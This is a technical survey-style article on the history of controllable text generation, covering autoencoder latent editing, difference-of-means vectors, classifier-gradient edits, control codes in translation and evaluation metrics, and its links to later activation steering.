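# Early controllable text generation (2015–2022) and its relation to later safety steering of language models

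## What controllable text generation set out to do

Controllable text generation is the part of natural language processing that tries to make a language model write text with a chosen property, called an attribute, such as a topic, a sentiment or the absence of insults. The field took shape between about 2015 and 2022, when language models were becoming fluent but users could control little beyond the opening words of a text. According to the survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the text any method produces must have the chosen attribute and also stay fluent, helpful and varied.

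Some techniques that researchers built to control sentiment and topic look much like later techniques for keeping a model honest or making it refuse harmful requests. Whether they are the same depends on what each one does inside the model.

### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text $x$ is the product of these steps:

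$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define the network, so that the model assigns real text a high probability. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The method used to choose each token from the model's probabilities affects the text. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model puts most of the probability on Canberra but some on Melbourne and Sydney, so a random draw will sometimes give a wrong answer. Always taking the most probable token avoids this but tends to produce repeated phrases. Three settings fall between these two methods. A low temperature sharpens the distribution, top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling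 keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. All three change how predictable the text is, but none selects for a topic or tone.

Most of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. CTRL, trained by Keskar and colleagues, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward block processes each position separately. Each block adds its result to the token's vector, and researchers later called this running total the residual stream. The vectors computed inside the network are its activations, or hidden states. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

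Each attention layer computes a key and a value for every token. It matches later tokens against the key and passes the value on to those that match. Programs store these keys and values to avoid computing them again. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Plug and Play Language Models* that earlier tokens influence later predictions only through the stored keys and values, so changing them affects everything the model writes afterwards.

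### From p(x) to p(x given a)

Training of this kind yields $p(x)$, the distribution of text in general. The user wants $p(x \mid a)$, the distribution of text that has attribute $a$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(x \mid a) = \frac{p(x)\,p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

The denominator is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect comparisons between texts. The base model, which is the pretrained model being controlled, supplies $p(x)$. An attribute model estimates $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that a given text has the attribute. The attribute model can be a classifier or even a list of words.

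Suppose the base model gives two continuations of "The potato" probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. The first is about vegetables in season and the second praises a recipe. A sentiment classifier gives the first a 0.2 chance of being positive and the second a 0.9 chance. Multiplying each continuation's two probabilities gives 0.006 and 0.009, so the recipe continuation goes from a third as likely as the vegetable one to one and a half times as likely.

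The rule doesn't provide a way to sample from the product. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, there are about $10^{86}$ continuations of 20 tokens, far too many to score. The attribute is also a property of the finished text, but the model generates one token at a time, so a method has to predict early on which openings will lead to a positive ending. Some methods approximate the product during generation. Others avoid the problem by training a model that gives $p(x \mid a)$ directly.

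### Where one can intervene

Keep the prompt "The potato" and the attribute of positive sentiment. There are four places at which to push.

One way to control a model's output is through its training text. Product reviews come with star ratings, so a developer can put the rating before each review, train the model on the labeled text, and later put the top rating before the prompt "The potato" to get a positive continuation. The developer has to choose the labels before training a large model.

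A developer can also change the weights of a finished model by training it further on cheerful text, or by rewarding it whenever a classifier judges its output positive. The model then writes cheerfully without any label. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that each new attribute needs data and costly retraining, and that the changes can damage the model's general fluency and diversity.

Another method freezes the weights and changes the activations. While the model processes "The potato", a program alters the vectors inside the layers to make praise more likely in the text that follows. The direction of the change can come from a classifier's gradient, which is the direction that raises the classifier's score fastest, or from a vector prepared in advance.

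Finally, a program can edit the next-token probabilities without changing the model's internals. For example, after "The potato is", it can raise the probability of "delicious", lower that of "rotten", and rescale the distribution to sum to one.

The prompt is another way to control a model's output, and today it is the easiest. In 2019 it gave weak control; Keskar and colleagues describe prompts as only a rough guide or starting point for the text.

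From about 2015, researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress a sentence into a single vector, and edited that vector. By 2017, others were using word lists to reweight candidate words. In 2019, CTRL put labels before its training text, and the plug-and-play model of Dathathri and colleagues (PPLM) steered activations with a classifier's gradient. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used a second, smaller language model to reweight candidates for the next token. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) searched for a vector that makes a frozen model write one particular sentence. According to the history in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), from 2023 researchers computed such vectors from contrasting prompts, and later work used them for goals such as safe answers without blanket refusal.

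### How researchers measure control

Attribute accuracy is the share of generated texts that have the wanted attribute, according to a classifier or human annotators. The two can disagree widely. Dathathri and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, that others had fine-tuned for positive sentiment. A classifier found the right sentiment in 77.8% of its texts, but annotators, who saw the texts side by side with PPLM's, found it in 13.3%. The choice of classifier also matters. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, point to three papers on sentiment control that each used a different test set and a different classifier. They reran 12 systems under shared conditions, with three classifiers each for sentiment and topic, and most results were worse than originally reported. GeDi's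 sentiment accuracy also depended on how the classifiers were combined. It was 91.2% as an average of the three and 97.4% by majority vote.

Perplexity is the usual automatic stand-in for fluency. A language model, often a different one from the writer, scores the text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 40 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 40 equally likely tokens. Researchers read low perplexity as a sign of fluency, but repetitive text also scores low because it is predictable. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and fluency across 48 combinations of model and control method. The fluency scores came from another language model but agreed reasonably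 well with the researchers' own blind ratings. One model steered toward "carrot" kept writing "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Perplexity figures from 2019 to 2022 therefore mean little without a human rating or a measure of repetition.

Many of the early papers do have one. Human annotators typically rate fluency from 1 to 5; Dathathri and colleagues had three people rate each passage. Distinct-n measures repetition and variety. Researchers trace it to *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015), a paper about chatbots that kept answering "I don't know". Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (runs of n words) divided by the total number of n-grams. The carrot sentence has ten words, six of them different, so its distinct-1 is 0.6. Macocco and colleagues found that this ratio, computed for each text and then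 averaged, correlated with fluency at 0.81, the best result among their measures that take little compute.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a reference text, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Subramani and colleagues use it to measure how well a given sentence is reproduced, where a score near 100 means success. When they try to turn a negative review into a positive one, they compare the output with the input to measure how much of the original wording survived, and call the result self-BLEU. Liang and colleagues use the same name for the overlap among a model's own outputs, where a low score is good.

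### Why control usually costs fluency

Fluency comes from the base model's probabilities, and control moves the text away from them. A program that edits next-token probabilities can select words that fit the attribute but not the sentence. Using a classifier adds another problem, because it is reliable only on text like its training data. Dathathri and colleagues warn that following the classifier's gradient unchecked soon leads to unnatural text that the classifier wrongly scores as having the attribute. To prevent this, they penalise KL divergence, a measure of how far the steered model's distribution has moved from the original one.

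The later layers have only processed activation vectors within a certain range. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how strong or accumulated steering pushes the vectors out of that range in length or direction, which causes repetition and raises perplexity.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out part of this mathematically. Their steering vector is a difference of means, the average activation for examples with an attribute minus the average for examples without it. They multiply it by a steering strength $\alpha$ and add it to the activations. In a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity, here measured on the training data) rises in proportion to $\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is small. No steering direction lowers it, since the model already fits the data as well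 as it can. The rise is steeper when the vector favours some likely next tokens much more than others. In a real transformer, when $\alpha$ is very large, the output depends only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. Tests on eleven language models showed both effects.

Some of that rise reflects the intended steering rather than damage, since a model steered to be cheerful should predict gloomy text badly, however well it writes. But Macocco and colleagues measured losses in the output itself. When activation steering got a concept into a base model's text, fluency dropped sharply, partly because the text became repetitive. Prompting and fine-tuning inserted the concepts with less harm, so the damage depends on the method. On models trained to follow instructions, activation steering hardly inserted the concepts at all.

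More strength does not always give more control, either. Across 50 behaviours, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found that the expression of a trait rises and then falls as $\alpha$ grows. The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts a steady increase in the probability of the target concept, probably because it treats a concept as a set of words. A model that repeats "happiness" is still on the topic of joy, but it no longer displays a personality.

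### Three aims that "safety" can blur

Most of the early work aimed to control style and topic. No style or topic is better than another in itself. A horror writer and a travel agent, for example, want different tones, and the method should serve both.

Detoxification is the attempt to reduce insults, threats, hate and obscenity in generated text. It does have a preferred direction, and it was part of the field early on. Dathathri and colleagues tested their method with a toxicity classifier in 2019, and in 2020 Krause and colleagues presented GeDi as a way to make large models "safer and more controllable". Liang and colleagues list detoxification under "safety control". Detoxification is technically similar to sentiment control, because a classifier can usually judge the attribute from the text alone.

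Controlling traits such as honesty or refusal is different because the generated text alone is not enough to judge them. Whether a sentence is honest depends on what is true and on what the model has represented internally, and a refusal is right or wrong depending on the request. Recent work targets such traits. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steers models towards honesty and compassion, and the 50 behaviours in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* include forms of misalignment as well as personality traits and styles.

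To say that controllable generation came "before the safety framing" is accurate only for this control of traits. For toxicity it would be false.

### What it means for one method to contain another

Two methods are related in the strictest sense when they perform the same operation on the model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write activation steering as $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is an activation and $v$ the steering vector. Subramani and colleagues had already added vectors to the activations of a frozen GPT-2 in 2022, though they obtained the vectors by a different procedure and used them for a different purpose.

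Two methods can also approximate the same target distribution in quite different ways. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) distinguish choosing a distribution that describes the wanted behaviour from approximating it. They treat fine-tuning and PPLM as two ways to approximate it. Methods with the same target can still produce different text, because their approximations can fail in different ways.

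The loosest sense is a shared general idea, such as using a classifier to push text towards an attribute. So many methods fit that description that it establishes very little.

Survey categories do not show which sense applies. *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2020) sorts the methods by five modules of the generation process. Liang and colleagues sort them by stage and group PPLM with GeDi as interventions during decoding, although PPLM changes stored keys and values and GeDi changes only the output probabilities. Using the same operation does not establish influence either, because a later team can arrive at it without knowing the earlier paper. For steering vectors, at least, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) acknowledges the link by naming their extraction from pretrained models among the early foundations of activation steering.

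## Changing a sentence's latent code with autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that learn to copy their input. The encoder compresses a sentence into one vector, the latent code, and the decoder reconstructs the sentence from it. This code represents the whole sentence before the decoder writes the first word, whereas an ordinary next-token model has no such vector. A researcher who knows how the code represents sentiment can therefore change the code so that the decoder writes the same review with a different sentiment.

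Training an autoencoder to copy sentences doesn't by itself produce codes that a program can edit. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) encoded two sentences with a plain autoencoder and decoded points on the straight line between their codes. One point between "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal" decoded to "horses are to buy any groceries". The decoder could handle codes from training but not the points between them, which is where an edit moves a code.

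### The variational autoencoder

Bowman and colleagues therefore adapted the variational autoencoder (VAE), which had worked well on images. Its encoder gives each sentence a small region instead of a point. For every number in the code it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the program draws the actual code at random from that region:

$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x) \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

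The decoder predicts each word from $z$ and the words before it. Because the draw comes out differently each time, all the codes in a region have to lead back to the same sentence, or to one much like it. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q(z \mid x)$ is the sentence's region and $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution, called the prior. The first term rewards the decoder for reproducing the sentence. The second is the KL divergence between the region and the prior, and it penalises regions that are very narrow or far from the centre. Without it, the encoder would shrink every region to a point and the model would become a plain autoencoder again. With it, the regions fill the space, and a user can draw a random code from the prior and decode it into a new sentence.

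The two terms conflict because a code that carries information about its sentence has to differ from one sentence to the next, and any departure from the prior increases the penalty.

### Posterior collapse

In most of their training runs, Bowman and colleagues saw the KL term fall to zero. When this happens, which researchers call posterior collapse, the encoder gives every sentence the same region of the latent space, so the code is pure noise and the decoder ignores it.

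The decoder ignores the latent code because it also receives the preceding words. It is usually an LSTM, a recurrent network that was a standard design before the transformer, and it can predict the next word fairly well from those words alone. Early in training, the code is not yet useful but already adds to the loss through the KL term, so the quickest way to reduce the loss is to stop using the code. Once that happens, almost no training signal reaches the encoder, and the code stays unused.

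The team used two remedies, KL annealing and word dropout. KL annealing multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises from zero to one during training, so the encoder can store information freely at first and has to pack it more tightly later. Word dropout weakens the decoder by replacing some of the preceding words with an unknown-word marker during training, so the decoder has to rely on the code to fill the gaps.

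Both remedies together had a modest effect. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the VAE had a test negative log-likelihood of 101 (lower is better), against 100 for an ordinary recurrent language model. The KL term accounted for only 2 of the 101, or just under three bits, which is about enough to tell seven equally common kinds of sentence apart. When all the preceding words were hidden from the decoder, the KL term rose to 15 and the VAE scored 125, against 135 for a language model with the same restriction. But in a similar test on fiction, a decoder without preceding words produced text like "i i hear some of of of".

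With milder dropout, codes between those of two sentences decoded to readable text. Every sentence on a path from "he was silent for a long moment" to "it was my turn" was grammatical. The codes mostly captured length and parts of speech, along with some topic. But sentences with opposite sentiment, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile", could have similar codes. A smooth space was therefore not enough to control an attribute, and Bowman and colleagues suggested splitting the code into style and content as a next step.

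### Giving the attribute its own part of the code

*Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) splits the latent code into a free part $z$, which works as in a VAE, and an attribute part $c$, with one entry for sentiment and another for tense. The decoder, which the paper calls the generator, generates a sentence from both parts. Changing only the sentiment entry of $c$ from negative to positive, with $z$ fixed, should change the sentiment and preserve everything else.

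Training on reconstruction alone does little to make the generator follow $c$, so the model also includes a discriminator for each attribute, a classifier that predicts $c$ from a generated sentence. If the generator was set to "positive" and the discriminator classifies the sentence as negative, the error should indicate how to adjust the generator.

With images, the discriminator's error can flow back through the generated picture as a gradient. Choosing a discrete word blocks that gradient, because a tiny change in the weights either leaves the word the same or replaces it with another. Hu and colleagues got around this with "soft words", in which the generator passes on its whole probability vector at each training step. The vector is $\mathrm{softmax}(o_t/\tau)$, where $o_t$ holds the word scores and $\tau$ is the temperature. If it gives 0.7 to "good" and 0.3 to "dull", the discriminator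 receives a blend of 70% of the word vector for "good" and 30% of the one for "dull". This blend changes smoothly with the weights, so a gradient exists. The temperature is lowered during training, which brings each blend closer to a single word.

Another loss protects the rest of the sentence. The encoder reads the soft sentence and has to recover the $z$ it came from. The generator minimises the sum

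$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}} + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{c} + \lambda_z \mathcal{L}_{z}$$

with both weights $\lambda$ set to 0.1. Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}}$ is the VAE objective with its sign reversed, $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the discriminator's error and $\mathcal{L}_z$ the encoder's. In the team's samples, a model without the last term paired "the acting is bad" with "the movie is so much fun" when only the sentiment entry changed. A model with it paired "the film is strictly routine!" with "the film is full of imagination", which at least keeps the subject and the phrasing.

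Training alternates between two phases, extending the wake-sleep algorithm of 1995. In the wake phase, the encoder infers $z$ from a real sentence, the discriminator infers $c$, and the generator learns to rebuild the sentence. In the sleep phase, the generator writes sentences from random values of $z$ and $c$. The $c$ used to generate each sentence serves as a noisy label that requires no human labeling. The discriminator learns from these sentences and from human-labeled examples, and the generator learns from the errors of the discriminator and the encoder.

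Hu and colleagues trained the model on 1.4 million sentences from film reviews, none longer than 15 words, and tried three sources of sentiment labels. A separate classifier, about 90% accurate on a standard test, judged 30,000 generated sentences. The generated sentences had the chosen sentiment 85.1% of the time with 2,837 labeled sentences, 70.7% with 250 labeled sentences, and 70.1% with only a list of 2,700 labeled words. An earlier VAE that used labels but no discriminators reached 82.2%, 67.9% and 66.0%, so the discriminators added about three or four points. It is more striking that a word list can teach sentence-level sentiment at all, although guessing would already give 50%. The paper also includes failures, such as "he is a horrible actor 's most part".

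### Rewriting a given sentence

Hu and colleagues mainly generated new sentences. Rewriting an existing sentence is harder because the output also has to keep its content. Hardly any pairs of reviews say the same thing with opposite sentiment, so *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (Shen, Lei and colleagues, 2017) used unpaired training data: 250,000 negative and 350,000 positive sentences from Yelp restaurant reviews, again with at most 15 words each.

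The encoder takes a sentence and its sentiment and produces a content code. The generator takes a content code and a sentiment and writes a sentence. To turn a negative review positive, one encodes it with the negative label and decodes the resulting code with the positive label. The team avoided a VAE because its KL term strips the code of detail that a rewrite needs.

Changing sentiment this way works only if positive and negative reviews share the same kinds of content code. In the simpler version of the model, a discriminator learns to predict from the code whether a sentence came from a positive or negative review, and the encoder learns to produce codes that make this prediction fail. The cross-aligned version instead applies two discriminators to the generator's activations. One compares the activations produced when reproducing real positive sentences with those produced when turning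 negative sentences positive, and the other does the same in the opposite direction. This trains the rewrites as a group to resemble real reviews of the target sentiment, since there is no correct rewrite of each sentence to train on.

A classifier found the intended sentiment in 78.4% of the cross-aligned model's rewrites, compared with 48.3% for the simpler version and 23.2% for a VAE. Hu and colleagues' earlier model scored 83.5%, and human judges also rated it higher for sentiment and fluency. But when judges assessed whether a rewrite kept the meaning and reversed the sentiment, the two models scored about the same, with 41.5% for the cross-aligned model and 41.0% for Hu and colleagues' model, which often produced the intended sentiment by changing the topic. For example, it turned "my goodness it was so gross" into "my husband 's steak was phenomenal", while the cross-aligned model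 wrote "my goodness was so awesome".

Both designs assume that training can separate the attribute from the rest of the code. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a related model whose encoder is trained to hide sentiment from a discriminator. With the strongest adversarial pressure, the discriminator was right only 52% of the time by the end of training, close to guessing. But a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished codes, recovered the sentiment in 85% of cases, which showed that the encoder had learned to fool one particular discriminator while the codes still contained the sentiment.

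"Multiple-Attribute Text Rewriting" (Lample et al., 2019) concluded that separating sentiment from the rest of the latent code was both difficult and unnecessary. Its model leaves sentiment in the code and uses back-translation to train the decoder to override it. The model rewrites a positive review as a negative one, then learns to turn that rewrite back into the original, which is the training target.

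### Adding a difference of mean codes

If the code still contains the attribute, one can also look for the direction in which the attribute varies and move the code in that direction. Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) did this in *Educating Text Autoencoders* without using labels in training, but they first had to reduce the disorder in the codes.

They started from an adversarial autoencoder, which replaces the KL term with a discriminator that pushes the codes, as a group, to look like draws from the prior. This avoids collapse, but the objective does not reward giving similar sentences similar codes. They proved that, for a sufficiently powerful encoder and decoder, every one-to-one assignment of sentences to codes can score equally well. In a toy test with five clusters of binary sequences, the autoencoder reproduced every sequence perfectly but mixed up the clusters in its code space.

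The remedy was to delete each input word with probability 0.3 and train the decoder to restore the original sentence. Suppose the program deletes the last word of "the soup was cold" and of "the soup was hot". The encoder receives "the soup was" both times and produces the same code, from which the decoder must be able to recover either sentence. The decoder does this best when the codes of the two full sentences are close together. In tests on Yelp, the codes preserved the neighbourhoods of similar sentences 1.5 to 2 times as well as they did without the deletions.

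Changing sentiment then takes a few lines of arithmetic. The researchers encoded 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, averaged each group and subtracted:

$$v = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{x \in \text{positive}} E(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{100}\sum_{x \in \text{negative}} E(x)$$

To make a sentence more positive, the method encodes it, adds a multiple of $v$ and decodes the result, which gives $G(E(x) + \alpha v)$. Here $v$ is the average code of the positive sentences minus the average code of the negative ones. Sentences in both groups vary in many ways, such as the dish they mention, their length and their wording, but most of that variation averages out, so the subtraction leaves what differs consistently between the groups.

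Given the input "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy", the decoder wrote "the food is tremendous and fresh" with $\alpha = 1$ and "the food is sensational and fresh" with $\alpha = 1.5$. Both outputs kept the subject and still described it with two adjectives. With $\alpha = 2$ the output was "the food is gigantic", which is no longer a judgement of the food. The ordinary adversarial autoencoder left the sentence unchanged with $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, and wrote "the food is entirely and beef" with $\alpha = 2$.

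The scores over the whole test set follow the same course. Self-BLEU, as before, measures how much of the input's wording survives.

| Model | Shift | Sentiment accuracy | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial autoencoder | $v$ | 7.2% | 86.0 | 33.7 |
| | $1.5v$ | 25.1% | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| | $2v$ | 57.5% | 27.4 | 139.8 |
| With denoising | $v$ | 36.2% | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| | $1.5v$ | 73.6% | 18.2 | 54.1 |
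| | $2v$ | 91.8% | 7.3 | 61.8 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | none | 81.7% | 12.4 | 38.4 |

Denoising made large shifts much less damaging to fluency, but it did not preserve the content. At the setting with 91.8% accuracy, almost none of the original wording remained. The cross-aligned autoencoder, which was trained for the task with labels, balances accuracy and content about as well and produces more fluent text. But vector arithmetic needs only 200 example sentences and no further training to handle a new attribute. The same team built a tense vector this way, and human judges found that it changed the tense correctly in 44.6% of the sentences they could assess.

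The difference of means is one of two parts of this work that later methods reuse. From 2023, researchers computed steering vectors by the same subtraction, but used the activations of a large language model. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues had instead found steering vectors by optimisation and compared them with autoencoder codes.

### Following a classifier's gradient

One fixed vector moves every sentence in the same direction. Wang, Hua and Wan (2019), in *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, computed a separate direction for each sentence. They trained an autoencoder with transformer layers, then a small classifier that reads sentiment from the code. To edit a sentence, they hold both networks fixed and change only the code:

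$$z^{*} = z - w\,\nabla_z \mathcal{L}\big(C(z),\, y'\big)$$

$C(z)$ is the classifier's output, $y'$ is the target attribute, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error between them. To lower the error, the program moves the code against the gradient $\nabla_z \mathcal{L}$, with $w$ as the step size. After each step, it checks the classifier's output and stops if it is close enough to $y'$, to keep the edit small. Otherwise, it shrinks $w$ and takes another step from the new code. If a fixed number of steps is not enough, it starts again from the original code with a larger $w$.

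The step size $w$ controls how strongly the method steers the sentence. The review "really good service and food" did not change at $w = 1$. It became "very good food but service is terrible!" at $w = 3$ and "very terrible service and food!" at $w = 6$. The classifier can also score several attributes at once. On beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression, the method set all five together, with 87% to 91% accuracy on each.

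This procedure closely resembles a known attack on classifiers, in which a tiny change along the gradient alters the label an image receives but not what a person sees. Wang and colleagues took the idea from that work but wanted a change that readers would notice, so they had a second classifier judge the decoded text. It found the wanted sentiment in 95.4% of the Yelp rewrites. Human ratings were more moderate, at 3.6 out of 5 for sentiment, 3.5 for content and 3.8 for fluency, but they were still the best of the nine systems compared. Wang and colleagues note that some edits merely attach a phrase that has the right sentiment but serves no purpose in the sentence.

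The comparison also reports a score of 72.3% for the cross-aligned autoencoder on Yelp sentiment, while the original paper reported 78.4% and the denoising paper 81.7%. A difference of a few points between methods from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

The gradient edit also reappeared later in 2019, when Dathathri and colleagues applied it to the activations of a pretrained transformer, with no autoencoder.

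### Why the approach lost ground

By 2020 these models could control attributes well. Russo, Hollenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Control, Generate, Augment*, trained a VAE that controls sentiment, tense and grammatical number together, and automatic checks found each attribute correct in 90% to 97% of its sentences. Human annotators found all three correct in 80% of a sample, but judged only 66% to be complete and coherent English. Most of the faulty sentences repeated words or broke off. Russo and colleagues mainly proposed using the model to produce extra training examples for classifiers, where an awkward sentence does little harm.

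The writing was weak partly because the decoders were small. Russo and colleagues used a single recurrent layer with 256 units, and Wang and colleagues used two transformer layers with vectors of 256 numbers. CTRL, from 2019, was far deeper and wider. Enlarging a VAE's decoder was not a simple fix, because a stronger decoder relies even less on the code and collapses more easily. The usual remedies for collapse deliberately weakened the decoder. When Shen, Mueller and colleagues tested a VAE with word dropout, one of these remedies, its best reconstruction BLEU was 12.8, too low for a faithful rewrite.

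Each autoencoder was also limited to the kind of text it was trained on. One trained on restaurant reviews could only write restaurant reviews, and moving to a new domain meant training the encoder and decoder again. A pretrained language model could already continue almost any prompt, so a method that steered one could cover far more domains from the start.

The sentences were also short. Russo and colleagues note that their limit of 20 tokens was high for the field, and the Yelp sentences that Wang and colleagues used average about nine words. Subramanian and colleagues criticised these benchmarks for testing one attribute on very short, isolated sentences with noisy labels, and moved to whole reviews. The labels were noisy because each sentence inherited the star rating of its review, even if it was a neutral sentence about parking. One vector can hold most of a nine-word sentence, but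 Bowman and colleagues had already found that reconstructions became less accurate as sentences got longer.

The incomplete separation of style from content probably mattered less than these limits. The arithmetic and the gradient edit both worked on codes that mixed style and content, and these were the methods that researchers later applied to other models.

### Text autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

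Recent text autoencoders are mostly used to generate text faster or in a different order. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) pack four tokens into one vector and train a language model to predict the next vector, which cuts the number of steps to a quarter. They ran into both of the problems from 2015. A plain autoencoder recovered over 99.9% of tokens from 10 numbers, but a small error in those numbers could produce unrelated text. A variational version tolerated such errors better, but parts of its code collapsed into noise. They stopped the collapse by no longer rewarding the model for pushing any entry's KL divergence below a fixed floor. They also enlarged the code to 128 numbers and hid random parts of the code and the input during training. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) still lists posterior collapse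 as a well-known challenge for text.

Other autoencoders provide the latent space for diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up step by step into a code that a decoder can turn into words. They work on all positions of a passage at once. *TextLDM* (2026) gives every token its own latent vector. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) trains the encoder, diffusion model and decoder together. The resulting model is 2 to 13 times faster than earlier diffusion language models and produces better text. According to *AURORA-LM* (2026), the same code has to be detailed enough to decode faithfully and regular enough for the diffusion model to learn. This tension resembles the one between the two terms of the VAE objective.

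Newer autoencoders have largely overcome the limits on length and decoder quality. Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026), in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, split one pretrained language model in two. The earlier layers are the encoder, the later layers are the decoder, and the activations between them are the code. Their best model reproduced 97.4% of news texts of up to 1,024 tokens word for word, compared with 13.4% for an earlier autoencoder with 15 times as many parameters. It needs a far larger code, with 256 vectors of 896 numbers each (about 229,000 numbers), while the model of Wang and colleagues uses 256 numbers for a sentence. The team used their model to generate image captions.

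Some researchers still edit latent codes to control meaning. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) treats adding and subtracting codes as a lightweight way to control text. The survey *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025) covers this arithmetic as well as searches that follow a classifier's gradient. According to the survey, the arithmetic depends on the assumption that attributes lie along straight, separate directions, while searching is more flexible but slower.

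In safety research, one recent autoencoder encodes vectors as text rather than text as vectors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), one network describes a language model's activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from the description, so the latent code is text that a person can read. The Anthropic researchers use these descriptions to audit models.

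## Control codes: labels prepended to the training text

A control code is a label, such as a review's star rating, that steers an ordinary language model without an autoencoder. A developer puts the label before the training text, and a user later puts it before a prompt. This method changes only the training data, not the model's design.

### Labels in machine translation

The idea of marking the input came partly from translation. A translator working from English into German has to choose between the familiar "du" and the polite "Sie", because English uses "you" for both. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) let the user choose. They trained a model on 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles. Using grammatical rules, they labelled each German sentence as polite, informal or neutral based on its pronouns and imperatives,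 then added a matching token to the end of the English sentence. The model could attend to that token while producing any word of the translation.

To keep the model from relying too much on the label, the program left about half of the polite and informal sentences unmarked, so that the model could still translate without one. It also gave about half of the neutral sentences a random label, which taught the model to ignore the label when a sentence addresses nobody.

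Without a label, the model translated 1,471 of 2,000 test sentences containing "you" informally. With the polite label, it translated only 64 informally, and with the informal label, only 28 politely. BLEU rose from 20.7 to 23.9 when the label matched the politeness of the human translation. But the label only changed the probabilities, so other words in the sentence could outweigh it. "You foolish boy" was translated with the informal "du" even under the polite label, because neither "foolish" nor "boy" is likely in polite speech.

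*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) used a token at the start of the input to name the target language. One model with 255 million parameters then covered twelve language pairs that had previously needed twelve models with 3 billion parameters in total, and BLEU fell by 5.6% on average. A model trained to translate between English and Spanish and between English and Portuguese could also translate directly from Portuguese to Spanish, a pair it had not been trained on. Its BLEU score was 24.75, compared with 31.50 for a model trained on that pair. Direct translation worked poorly for less related languages, and from Spanish to Japanese it scored about half as well as going through English.

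The team also tried mixing two labels. Inside the model, each label is a vector $e$, and they fed in a weighted average of the Japanese and Korean ones:

$$(1-w)\,e_{\text{ja}} + w\,e_{\text{ko}} = e_{\text{ja}} + w\,(e_{\text{ko}} - e_{\text{ja}})$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the sentiment arithmetic on autoencoder codes, a starting vector plus a multiple of a difference, but here the program changes an input vector, before the first layer. As $w$ increased, the output usually switched from one language to the other at around $w = 0.5$ instead of blending the two. Between Russian and Belarusian, one sentence came out in Ukrainian at intermediate values of $w$. Johnson and colleagues suggest that as a translation gets longer, the model attends less to the label at the start and more to the words it has already produced. If so, any label at the start of a long text could lose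 influence as the text goes on.

### Six attributes at once

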